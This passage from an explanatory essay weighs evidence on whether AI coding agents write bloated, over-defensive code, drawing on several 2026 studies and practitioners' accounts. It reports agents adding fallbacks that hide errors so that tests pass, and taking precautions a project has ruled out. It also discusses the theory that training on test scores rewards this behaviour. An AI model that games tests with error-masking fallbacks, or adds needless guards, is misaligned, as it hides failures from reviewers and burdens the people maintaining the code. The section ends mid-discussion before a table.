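A developer who writes every discount herself notices that the fourth took longer than the first, and she knows she may have to write the fifth. Kakkar says that when he did the work himself, he naturally made the code easier to work on later. An agent in a new session has no memory of the earlier patches and gains nothing from making the next one easier.

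A large company can put its staff in nearly the same position by giving each request to a different developer and rewarding developers for how many requests they close. Agents are therefore much closer to developers at a company with high staff turnover than to the two developers at the print shop. Reviewers could notice the problem in both cases but often don't. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests often duplicated existing code and that reviewers reacted to them neutrally or even positively.

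## The case that the fault lies with instructions, or matters less than critics think

Other engineers accept much of what the critics report but disagree about what causes it or how much it matters. They make four arguments, some of which conflict. For instance, one supports leaving old code alone, while another supports rewriting it freely.

### People get the code they accept

Zilberfeld (2026), in *Is AI Making Code Worse?*, argues that code gets worse when nobody reads or improves it, whoever wrote it. Willison also holds the team responsible in *AI should help us produce better code*, where he writes, "Shipping worse code with agents is a choice." He says that if quality drops after a team adopts agents, the team should find out which part of its process caused the drop and fix it.

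At the print shop, the developer asked for the charity discount in one sentence. If she had added that every customer record has a "charity" field and that the agent should correct any test whose records lack it, the agent would probably have repaired the old test and written no fallback. Her colleague could also have rejected the fallback in review.

But to write that instruction, she had to know in advance that an old test lacked the field. Such a rule is much easier to write after an agent has made the mistake. Willison recommends doing this systematically and cites a company called Every, which ends each coding project by writing down what worked so that later agents can use it. A team that does this still has to deal with each kind of mistake at least once.

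*AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* blames engineers more broadly, because models learned from the code that engineers published. GitHub hosts more than 518 million projects, most of them personal, inactive or abandoned, while companies such as Stripe keep their best code private. This could explain why agents write mediocre code unless told otherwise. It does not explain excess error handling very well, since student projects and rushed scripts are more likely to have too few checks than too many.

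The management argument has two parts. The first is that whoever merges code is responsible for it. Few critics would dispute that, and it is compatible with everything they say about how agents write by default. The second, a factual claim, is that agents write good code when people instruct them properly. To disprove it, someone would have to tell agents which failures matter and what the design guarantees, and still get the same needless checks. Ronacher says this happens to him, but that is one programmer's report.

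Careful reading is also hard to arrange. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes an engineer whose features, written with Claude Code, crashed his company's product twice. His boss told him he would lose his job if it crashed a third time. The engineer said that code you didn't write is "famously hard" to understand, and that people easily skip this step when they are all trying to work ten times faster. Some employers add to the pressure. According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, companies such as Meta and Uber track how much their engineers use AI and consider it in performance reviews.

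Agents also give people more to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. Zilberfeld may well be right that unread code causes the trouble, but a team can't fix it just by deciding to read everything if its agents write faster than its engineers read.

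### Agents make tedious refactoring cheap

Willison goes further and argues that a careful team can end up with better code than it had before agents. In his experience, a lot of technical debt is simple but slow to remove. A team might have called something "teams" in its code when it should have said "groups", then corrected the word only on the screen because changing it everywhere was too much work. Or it might have a file of several thousand lines that needs splitting.

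He gives jobs like these to an agent that works in the background. When the pull request arrives, he merges it, asks for changes or throws it away. He loses very little if an attempt fails, so he thinks even minor flaws are now worth fixing.

Willison also uses agents to avoid choosing a poor design. For example, a team might want to know whether Redis, a fast data store, can handle the activity feed of a site with thousands of simultaneous users. An agent can build a simulation from a single prompt, and the team can increase the load until something breaks. The team can also test several alternatives at the same time, whereas before agents many teams would have picked one without testing it.

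Some evidence suggests that agents do this kind of work in practice. *Agentic Refactoring* found that refactoring was an explicit aim of 26.1 percent of the roughly 15,000 agent commits it examined in open-source Java projects. These refactorings made the code slightly simpler by standard measures. In a study of how its own staff use Claude Code, Anthropic found that 8.6 percent of tasks fixed small annoyances, including refactoring that people say they would normally put off. Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its service to a thousandth of the previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Those fixes may not have improved the design, but they are the sort of slow, dull work that Willison has in mind.

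Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, has seen the opposite. He warns, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, that agents discourage refactoring and lower the bar for what teams release. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2025) cites a GitClear analysis that found that refactoring declined in 2024 while duplicate code increased. That was before Claude Code came out, when developers mostly used AI to suggest code that they then pasted in or accepted. The figures are therefore weak evidence about agents that can carry out a whole refactoring, though they suggest that access to AI help doesn't make teams tidy up their code.

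Agents may also have more trouble refactoring code written by agents than code written by humans. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, where agents continued from either human or agent code, the disadvantage of starting from agent code was largest on refactoring tasks. Success rates fell by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with about 4 points on bug fixes. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and one of the four models did slightly better on them when it started from agent code.

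In all of Willison's examples, a person has already noticed the problem and decided what the code should look like. Critics complain that agents don't notice such problems, which Willison doesn't dispute here. He argues that when a person notices one, fixing it now takes little enough effort to be worth doing. He would be wrong if teams that followed his advice for a year still found duplication growing and each change taking longer. None of these studies followed such teams.

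### Old code has survived its users

Oren Eini, who writes as Ayende, reviews changes to a project that is more than fifteen years old and has over a million lines of code. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, he imagines someone who spends a week with an agent, adjusting how part of a system behaves and reviewing the results. Six months later, another agent is asked to change the same part and rewrites all of it. The new code may look better, but it no longer includes the corrections made during that week.

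Eini's argument holds even if an agent wrote the old code. People have since reviewed that code and users have relied on it under real loads, but nobody has reviewed or used the replacement. He cites Hyrum's law, under which somebody will depend on each of an interface's observable behaviors once it has enough users, whatever its makers promised. Eini thinks this takes surprisingly few users.

The discount rules could cause this kind of trouble. Suppose the chain of if-statements takes 5 percent off a large order and then 3 percent off what remains for a long-standing customer. A 2,000-euro order with both discounts comes to 1,843 euros. An agent that moves the rules into a table might add the percentages, take off 8 percent and charge 1,840 euros. The table is tidier, and the tests may all pass if none covers a customer who gets both discounts. But a customer who checks invoices against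 the shop's price list will find they no longer match.

Large changes are also hard to review because the reviewer has to understand how the changed code interacts with everything else. Eini says the difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the change, though this is an impression, not a measurement. In one week he reviewed pull requests ranging from a few hundred lines to more than 10,000, and he thinks one that large is worth the effort of reviewing only for a major feature. Where possible, he prefers new code to changes in validated code.

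The best defence of an agent that adds a fourth if-statement to discount code is probably that the reviewer can see the whole change at once and the three existing discounts still work as customers expect.

This defence is weaker for code that nobody has relied on for long. Kakkar's three near-copies were only weeks old when he merged them, and the fallback in the charity discount was minutes old when the agent finished. None of this code had been in use long enough for an agent to treat it as proven. Eini also says that clear boundaries and a consistent architecture matter as much as before, partly because they reduce how much a model has to read to make a change.

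If agents' redesigns caused no more trouble in real use than their patches, engineers would have much less reason to prefer patches. Benchmarks can't easily show whether this is true, because they score code with tests, and Hyrum's law is about behaviour that users rely on but nobody thought to test.

### A better model can rewrite it later

Eini raises but rejects the argument that a team might stop worrying about maintainability if a model can regenerate a whole feature from scratch and respect every constraint. Technical debt seems to be getting easier to remove, and some programmers expect next year's models to clean up the complexity that this year's models create.

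How well this works depends on how often the code changes in the meantime. In the invented figures for the discount rules, ten discounts take 17.5 hours in total if the shop redesigns after the third. Suppose the shop keeps patching instead, until a new model can do the redesign for free:

- If the model arrives after the fifth discount, the total is 15 hours, so waiting was the better choice.
- If it arrives after the sixth, the total is 17.5 hours, the same as redesigning early.
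- If it arrives after the eighth, the total is 24 hours.

Waiting is therefore a sensible policy for code that rarely changes and a bad one for code that changes every week.

Some programmers also doubt that the usual rules of good code still matter. Programmers avoid repetition because a person who fixes one copy of a function may forget the others. These doubters argue that an agent can find and change every copy, and that if each page of a website has its own copy, a change to one page can't break the rest.

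Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether clean code helps coding agents. They built six pairs of codebases in which both versions behave the same but one is cleaner. For three pairs, agents made clean code worse by duplicating logic, merging small functions into large ones and adding code that does nothing. For the other three, agents tidied messy code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

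The model passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to whether it completed the work. On the cleaner code, it processed about 7 percent less text and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness. The company would presumably have benefited from a higher pass rate on clean code, so their finding of no real difference is more believable.

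The savings varied a lot between tasks. In one codebase, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with about ten named helpers each. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it processed 35 percent less text. In another, the clean-up had left the central logic unchanged and split the surrounding code into more functions, and the agent processed 8 percent more. It seems to help an agent more to be able to find the right code by name than to have tidy code in general.

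The experiment couldn't show whether mess builds up from task to task, because each run was a single task. The model also passed more than 90% of the tests on both versions, so clean code couldn't have raised the pass rate much. And repeated code can mislead an agent, as when Claude edited the wrong one of Kakkar's three near-copies.

The experiment by Patel and colleagues also suggests that tidiness matters less to the next agent than input checks and error handling do. When the next agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, the odds that the human code was the successful one were 1.83 times as high if the agent-written code had changed those parts. For example, the agent-written code might return an empty value where the human code raised an exception. But Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined directly to such a change.

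### Anthropic's claim that Claude has caught up

The plan to have a better model rewrite the code depends on future models writing better code than today's. Anthropic made a strong claim of this kind in *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, define good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on.

Anthropic says a gap between Claude's code and human code "persists, but is closing fast" when it comes to whether engineers can understand and build on it. Staff don't fully agree, but many believe Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and is "roughly at parity today". The company expects it to be better than human code within the year. A highlighted sentence on the same page presents parity as a fact and omits the disagreement.

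Anthropic is judging its own product. The success rates it publishes for Claude's code come from another Claude model acting as judge. Its only evidence for the claim about parity is the opinion of its staff, and it doesn't say how many hold that opinion or whether anyone compared code without knowing who wrote it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in the document along with a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic warns that its employees probably overestimate how much faster Claude makes them, and they could be making a similar mistake about quality.

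The opinion of Anthropic's engineers is still some evidence. They work with this code every day, and a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to say that its product had been worse than its own engineers a few months earlier. But Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so the engineers may have become used to its style. Code can also be as good as human code on average and still have too many fallbacks.

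The results from Patel and colleagues are consistent with what Anthropic's staff think about late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that autumn, did worse when it started from its own code on three of the four benchmarks, by 3.1 to 7.7 percentage points. It did better on the fourth, but that comparison had only 16 tasks. Repeating the experiment with a model from mid-2026 would be a fair test of the parity claim, and a gap as large as before would cast serious doubt on it.

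### Code that only machines can maintain

Ronacher also objects that even if models do catch up, a codebase that agents write, review and repair may become impossible for people to maintain without agents' help. He asks what happens to its owners if trade restrictions cut off the best models, or if the price becomes unbearable. He remembers paying for compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer, but he could buy one once and keep it.

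Suppose the print shop's discount rules grow to forty if-statements that only an agent can follow. If the agent is unavailable, the two developers can't correct a wrong invoice or explain to a customer why she owes 1,843 euros. Ronacher wants to be able to explain what his software does, under pressure, without first asking a model.

Enthusiasts sometimes reply that nobody reads a compiler's output either. An essay on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, rejects the comparison. A compiler gives the same output every time and leaves the programmer with the original source code, whereas a language model's output may vary and people often throw away the prompt. The essay adds that code that is easy to produce takes more effort to understand. Programmers who write code slowly come to understand it as they work, but somebody has to read generated code afterwards to understand it.

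Teams may also lose shared knowledge. Willison (2026) quotes a later post in which Ronacher recalls that changing a colleague's code used to mean reading it, asking questions and perhaps talking to another team that depended on it. Ronacher thinks much of that slowness was waste, but some of it was how colleagues learned whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

Ronacher accepts that some software doesn't need this care. Many large systems were already too big for any one person to understand fully, and he asks whether it matters how a product is built if its users are happy. Nobody has to understand the print shop's export script for years to come, because an agent could write a new one in minutes. Someone does have to understand the payment function, because its owners may need to explain a mistake to a customer or a tax office.

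Researchers could measure how much harder agents' code is for people to work with by having developers take over code from agents and from other developers, then comparing how well they do. Patel and colleagues considered this but decided they could not recruit enough developers.

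## What maintainers reject, and how much of it is unnecessary code

Patel and colleagues asked developers to take over agents' code and keep working on it. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers only had to say whether they would merge a change to their own project. The study covers models that are now more than a year old, but it is still the most direct evidence on what experienced engineers reject.

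### How METR ran the study

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. An agent gets an old problem report and the project's code from that time, and its change counts as working if it passes the project's tests. METR collected changes that five models had written for 95 of these tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

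Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' changes. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed on GitHub, as they normally would. METR did not tell them which changes came from an agent, though some may have guessed from the style. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

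METR made some allowances for the agents. It deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the changes had passed an automated grader.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers sometimes reject good work. To find out how often, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. They rated about 85 percent of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches or taste.

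METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's changes, the model scores 34 / 68, or 50 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean they accept the model's changes as often as the human changes the projects had already merged. Test scores need no correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On this scale, the models' scores with maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so a different set of volunteers could have produced a noticeably different average.

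METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. That seems fair, because when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks, they found only one task where a valid change had failed the tests.

METR also roughly estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but would satisfy maintainers half the time only on tasks that take a person about 8 minutes.

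METR does not conclude that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human author usually revises a change after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, with human changes averaging about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about the large features where reviewers complain of error handling in every layer.

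### Whether maintainers' verdicts improved

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but METR calls this weaker evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference is 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

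Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same data to make a bolder claim, that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. It left out one model at a time, fitted a line to the rest and checked how well the line predicted the missing model's merge rate. A flat line predicted better than a gently rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129.

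Five models are too few to support that conclusion. When one is hidden, the line is fitted to only four noisy points, so a rising line can predict badly even if the real trend is upward. The analysis does show that METR's data are not enough to establish that merge rates rose after early 2025.

### The reasons maintainers gave

METR's form listed three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Maintainers would have merged only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's changes worked and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

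Maintainers rejected some passing changes because they did not solve the problem, which is a bug the tests missed and not a case of unnecessary code. Tests on other benchmarks miss such bugs too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the fault OpenAI's engineers named most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

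The "quality" category does not show how many rejections were due to unnecessary code either, because it includes wordy code, bad style and ignoring a project's conventions. A maintainer would put a pointless fallback and a badly named function in the same category. METR did not ask how important the changed code was, or whether the agent had put its effort in the wrong place.

### Most real rejections come without a reason

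Discussions of real pull requests reveal even less. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers 654 pull requests closed without merging in popular open-source projects, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9 percent of cases, nobody explained the decision.

When people gave a reason, it was seldom the excess complexity or poor design that critics would expect. Of the 545 agent pull requests, one was more complex than the problem warranted and five had a poor design. The rate of poor design was higher among the human pull requests, at six of 109. A more common reason was that the project had chosen another solution. Eight of the agent pull requests were too large to review properly, while none of the human ones were.

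This is only weak evidence against the critics. A maintainer can close a bloated pull request without commenting, and the large majority of rejections are of this silent kind. Nakashima and colleagues also accept that the remaining numbers are too small for strong claims about differences. Some of the pull requests came from people who were trying out an agent and did not intend to merge the result.

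Merging a pull request doesn't show that its code is good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. When they were merged, the agent pull requests that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that, on several measures, quality differed more among agents than between agents and people.

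### Removing code to see whether anything breaks

Reviewers can misjudge whether a line is necessary, so Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft used tests to check. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), they took changes that had solved their tasks, undid one block of changed lines at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They checked 6,728 changes that 18 recent models had made on SWE-bench Verified, as well as the developers' original changes.

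On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, and only three left clearly more, all of them versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests, which many reviewers would welcome. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09.

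This is strong evidence against the idea that agents write far more needless code than people do, at least in small fixes. Microsoft has an interest in the result because it owns GitHub, whose Copilot agent ran the models. Under a stricter check that also tried inputs the tests did not cover, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better. But that check used the developer's change as a guide to which behaviour was needed, so it was bound to favour developers.

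A more basic problem is that code counts as needed only if a test fails without it. The agent's fallback in the print shop's charity discount would count as needed because an out-of-date test fails without it. A check that prevents a rare but expensive failure would count as unneeded if nobody had written a test for that failure.

When Goel and colleagues ran the unneeded code on further inputs, 89 percent of the blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising an exception or hiding one. The other 11 percent were checks that had no effect or repeated another check. Only about a tenth of all blocks were unneeded, so completely useless checks made up roughly one block in a hundred. The header function from Entropic Thoughts had a zero-padding step that could never run, which seems to be an unusual kind of waste. Fallbacks that hide errors could be more common, but this experiment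 can't distinguish harmful ones from sensible ones.

Both agents and developers wrote a larger share of unneeded code on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 larger tasks in five programming languages, about a fifth of the blocks written by each were unneeded. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, and on the smaller tasks agents wrote 83 percent of it while working on the fix itself.

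### Why agents' solutions are longer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, looked at why some correct solutions are longer than the developer's. They set aside tests, documentation and new files, then had two language models label each longer solution with one or more causes:

- About 60 percent used more code than necessary to do the same thing.
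- Between 50 and 65 percent included changes that nobody had asked for.
- Between 20 and 30 percent were overly defensive, with checks or error handling that the developer had left out.
- Between 20 and 30 percent had too many comments or too much documentation.
- About 10 percent were over-engineered, for example with new layers or settings that the task did not need.

Defensive code is therefore a secondary cause of length in this sample. Even 20 to 30 percent may be too high, because the labelling models were instructed to treat the developer's solution as minimal and optimal, so they could mark a check as excessive when the developer had forgotten it. The percentages also exclude solutions no longer than the developer's, so they don't describe agents' changes in general.

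### Precautions against failures that cannot happen

Whether a precaution is pointless often depends on a fact about the project. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of tasks that differ in one such fact. In some pairs, only one version of the codebase guarantees that a value is valid, so checking it is unnecessary in that version but may be sensible in the other. The tasks include facts, such as "this is the final version", but no instructions about which precautions to take.

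Eight models made 9,600 attempts in Claude Code or Codex, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each attempt included the precaution. It agreed with human experts on 96.5 percent of a sample. When the fact made the precaution unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still took it in 11.2 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 58.7 percent. The average across all eight models was 24.2 percent, compared with 48.4 percent when the fact was missing or reversed. Agents respond to evidence about risk, but they often take the precaution even when it is unnecessary.

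Agents responded least to evidence that something in the project already dealt with the risk. When the project ruled out a failure, they still guarded against it 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent without that evidence. This category includes invariants, so the result supports Ronacher's complaint that models handle errors that a design has made impossible. Agents responded much better when the request set a limit, such as how many times to run a check, and excess precautions fell from 78.5 to 26.4 percent. Luo and colleagues point out that these limits were in the request, while the evidence that a failure was impossible was mostly in the project's files, where agents may have noticed it less.

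More capable models did not reliably take fewer unnecessary precautions. Opus 5 completed 95.8 percent of its tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 90.3 percent, but Opus 5 took them far more often. Tests rarely revealed the problem, since 92.7 percent of the attempts with an unnecessary precaution passed.

Luo and colleagues also asked something close to METR's question about newer models. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 successful attempts without knowing which model had made them. They would have accepted 78 percent of the attempts without an unnecessary precaution and 38 percent of those with one. But the questionnaire also asked them to mark unnecessary actions, which may have made them harsher. The precautions included backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation as well as code, and the developers were not reviewing their own projects, so the result can't show whether METR's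 maintainers would accept more work from the models of 2026.

### What agents add and what they leave out

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (2026), Erik Doernenburg, a software engineer at Thoughtworks, looks closely at a single case. He asked agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether automated software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, a similar service.

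Some requests to GitLab need a password-like token and others don't. An agent had written functions that always required one, so the program would not compile when another part of it had no token to pass. When Doernenburg showed the agent the error, it inserted empty text wherever a token was missing. The code then compiled, but empty text now meant "no token". The right fix was to mark the token as optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration. The agent had instead patched each place where the problem appeared, which is the kind of local reasoning Ronacher complains about.

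Doernenburg also found an unnecessary cache, which stores data for reuse, and complicated logic for a situation that does not arise in GitLab. Agents rewrote the logic for building web addresses in several places instead of using existing functions, and they often left out an option he needs for testing. He calls all this an anecdote. It also covers two set-ups. The empty-text fix came from a tool using Sonnet 3.5, and he found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, which he used months later, wrote better code.

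*More Code, Less Reuse* also found duplicated logic like this. It compared every new function in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, with the functions already there, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153, but these scores measure similarity, not the amount of duplicated code. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances of a close match.

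A sentiment model detected less anger and disgust in reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests than in their comments on people's. The model was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical discussion. *More Code, Less Reuse* suggests that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. Another possible explanation is that people don't bother getting angry with a program.

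Logging gives a better idea of where agents put their effort. A log is a program's record of what it does, such as "payment of 200 euros recorded", which developers rely on when something goes wrong. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones in the same projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4 percent of the projects.

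Agents mostly matched people in logging errors but recorded normal progress less often. In 32.5 percent of projects, people put a larger share of their log messages inside loops than agents did, and the reverse was much less common. In the print shop, an agent might log a failed payment but not a successful one, leaving the shop without the record it needs if a customer disputes a reminder. This fits the view that agents concentrate on failures, though the difference is modest. Agents seemed to add more log messages per line of code in some cases, but Ouatiti and colleagues traced most of that difference to the smaller size of the agents' changes.

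CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, has published two opposite versions of a finding on error checks. Its *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that did not. It says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common with AI, and that AI code often omits checks for missing values. *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, CodeRabbit's sponsored article on Stack Overflow's blog, describes the same comparison but says that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors".

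The first version is more likely to be right, because the study counted problems and the other items on both lists are problems. If so, the finding is evidence that agents add too few checks, and it doesn't support the claim that they add too many. An agent could still do both if it checks a value that is always present and fails to check one that may be missing. CodeRabbit, which profits from worry about AI code, used traces such as commit messages to guess who had written each pull request.

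### Testing whether effort follows importance

None of these studies measures whether agents put more effort into code that matters more. Goel and colleagues give every block the same weight. ParanoiaEval comes closest, because a few of its tasks involve single-use scripts. But it counts only excess precautions, so an agent that left a payment function unprotected would score well.

Researchers could adapt its pairs by giving agents three versions of the project that contains the function for looking up what a customer owes. The code, the request and the tests would be the same in all three, but the documentation would differ. In the first version, it would say that the program uses the function every night to send reminders, and that nobody checks them. In the second, it would say that a developer runs the function by hand once a month and compares the result with the bank statement. In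 the third, it wouldn't say what the function is for.

The table below shows, with invented figures, how many guards two kinds of agent might add on average.

| | Purpose unknown | Used by hand | Used every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only lacks information | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent with no sense of importance | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two agents differ only in the middle and right-hand columns. The researchers should state the purpose in the request for half of the attempts and in a project file for the other half. If an agent adjusts its guards only when the purpose is in the request, it can use the information but either doesn't find it in the file or doesn't apply it when it does.

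A fallback that returns 0 when a lookup fails is worse than no guard, so the researchers would have to test the guards as well as count them. They would need to cause failures on purpose, such as an unreachable database or a misspelled field, and see whether the program stops or sends wrong reminders. They could then compare the harm each guard prevents with the work of maintaining it.

Experienced engineers should do the same tasks under the same conditions. They might also write five guards for both the monthly script and the nightly reminders, although critics assume they would write one for the script and six for the reminders.

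## Does training on tests cause the excess error handling?

Many programmers suspect that models learned to write so many fallbacks because companies train them on tests, and code with a fallback passes more tests. Sean Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, calls this "my best guess". He had asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic. In his experience, an agent given such a task will also write a cruder method, such as grouping pages alphabetically, in case the proper one fails. Goedecke finds the fallback easy to remove from a finished change. It does more harm when he is trying out an idea and not reading every line, because he may unknowingly be judging the cruder method.

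Goedecke says he could be wrong and that the cause might instead be hidden instructions in the product or a deliberate choice by the company. BorisTheBrave proposes the same theory, prefaced with "I think", and adds that training doesn't penalize models for length or poor quality. Karpathy also blamed reinforcement learning. None of them offers evidence from a training run.

### How a test score could favour fallbacks

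Suppose a model's draft crashes in 10 percent of test runs and passes the rest. A fallback turns 30 percent of those crashes into passes, so the score rises from 90 to 93 percent. Without a penalty for extra code, training favours the version with the fallback. If the company subtracts more than 3 points for the extra code, that version scores below 90 and training favours the plain draft.

A 3-point difference is enough to make a model add the fallback habitually. One common training method compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average score for that task. If half the attempts include the fallback, the average is 91.5, so those attempts score 1.5 points above it and the others 1.5 below. Random variation would hide that difference on a single task, but its effect accumulates over many thousands of tasks.

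The weak point in this argument is the 30 percent figure. A fallback that returns 0 for a customer's debt still fails a test that expects 4,000 euros. It helps only if the test checks something else, such as whether the monthly report appears, or if 0 happens to be right. A fallback can also cause a failure. If a test checks that the program refuses a payment with no amount, a draft that raises an exception passes, but one that treats the amount as zero fails. In the example, the fallback reduces the total number of passes once it breaks more than one in 30 of the runs that would have passed. Whether training favours fallbacks therefore depends on what the companies' tests check, and outsiders can see very few of those tests.

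Some rewards create an incentive to avoid crashes even when the output is wrong. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes one that gives partial credit for running without crashing, because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to a program that only lacks a print statement and to one that cannot run. If a wrong answer earned a fifth of the credit for a right one, the fallback in the example would gain another 1.4 points from the 7 runs in 100 that it keeps from crashing but doesn't make correct. Pass-or-fail scoring, which is more common, doesn't have this extra incentive.

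Penalizing extra code can cause other problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a system called REAL, in which a reward for quality alone taught the model to produce empty code or comments. In another project, models learned that writing no code is always "secure". A company that penalizes extra code also has to reward working code, and balance the two correctly.

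### Other explanations

At least three other causes could produce the same habit, and each predicts something that the others do not.

| Possible cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Test scores favour fallbacks | Fallbacks become more common as training on tests goes on, and rarer if the tests fail code that hides errors |
| Models imitate published code | A model that has only learned from text, before any reinforcement learning, already writes as many |
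| Raters prefer code that looks thorough | Models also add comments, labels and features that no test checks, and add more of them after training on ratings |
| Models don't know which inputs can occur | The extra checks disappear once the model can see that an input is impossible |

Imitation is a plausible cause because tutorials often include error handling to teach it, and people publish many templates they call "production-ready". This fits Karpathy's impression that models kept trying to turn his teaching code into a commercial product. Models also learn from code that other models wrote. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that one project repeatedly asked a model to make code more secure and got "overengineered and low quality code". Training on that code made other models less useful.

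A company can train a model on ratings by having people, or another model, compare two answers and then training on the preferences. Someone with two minutes to choose between two functions may well pick the one that handles more cases. *Beyond Passing Tests* warns that a model's ratings of maintainability may partly reflect length, and the review found no study of code that controls for this.

Missing information certainly explains some of the checks, but probably not all, because the agents in ParanoiaEval often guarded against failures that the project's files ruled out.

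More than one of these causes could contribute. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen patterns that a model already writes occasionally, so the first fallbacks probably came from published code, even if training on test scores later made them common.

### An experiment on repairs that change too much

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether training on tests increases fallbacks. The nearest experiment measures unnecessary changes of every kind. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions with known correct versions, put one or two small faults in each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and asked models to fix them. The smallest repair is to undo the faults, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token (a unit of code such as a name, a number or a symbol).

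For each repair that passed the tests, they counted the tokens that the model had inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided by the length of the function before or after the repair, whichever was longer. They then subtracted the same figure for the smallest repair. For example, suppose a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair changes one. If the model changes 21 without making the function longer, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. They also counted the extra branches and layers of nesting that each repair added.

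Reviewers usually prefer repairs with a lower excess. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, and when they agreed that one was easier to review, it had the lower excess about 95 percent of the time. A high excess doesn't always mean waste, though, because 17 of 100 high-excess repairs checked were reasonable alternative fixes.

The models varied widely. The table gives results for four of them, run without extended reasoning, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with the added clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

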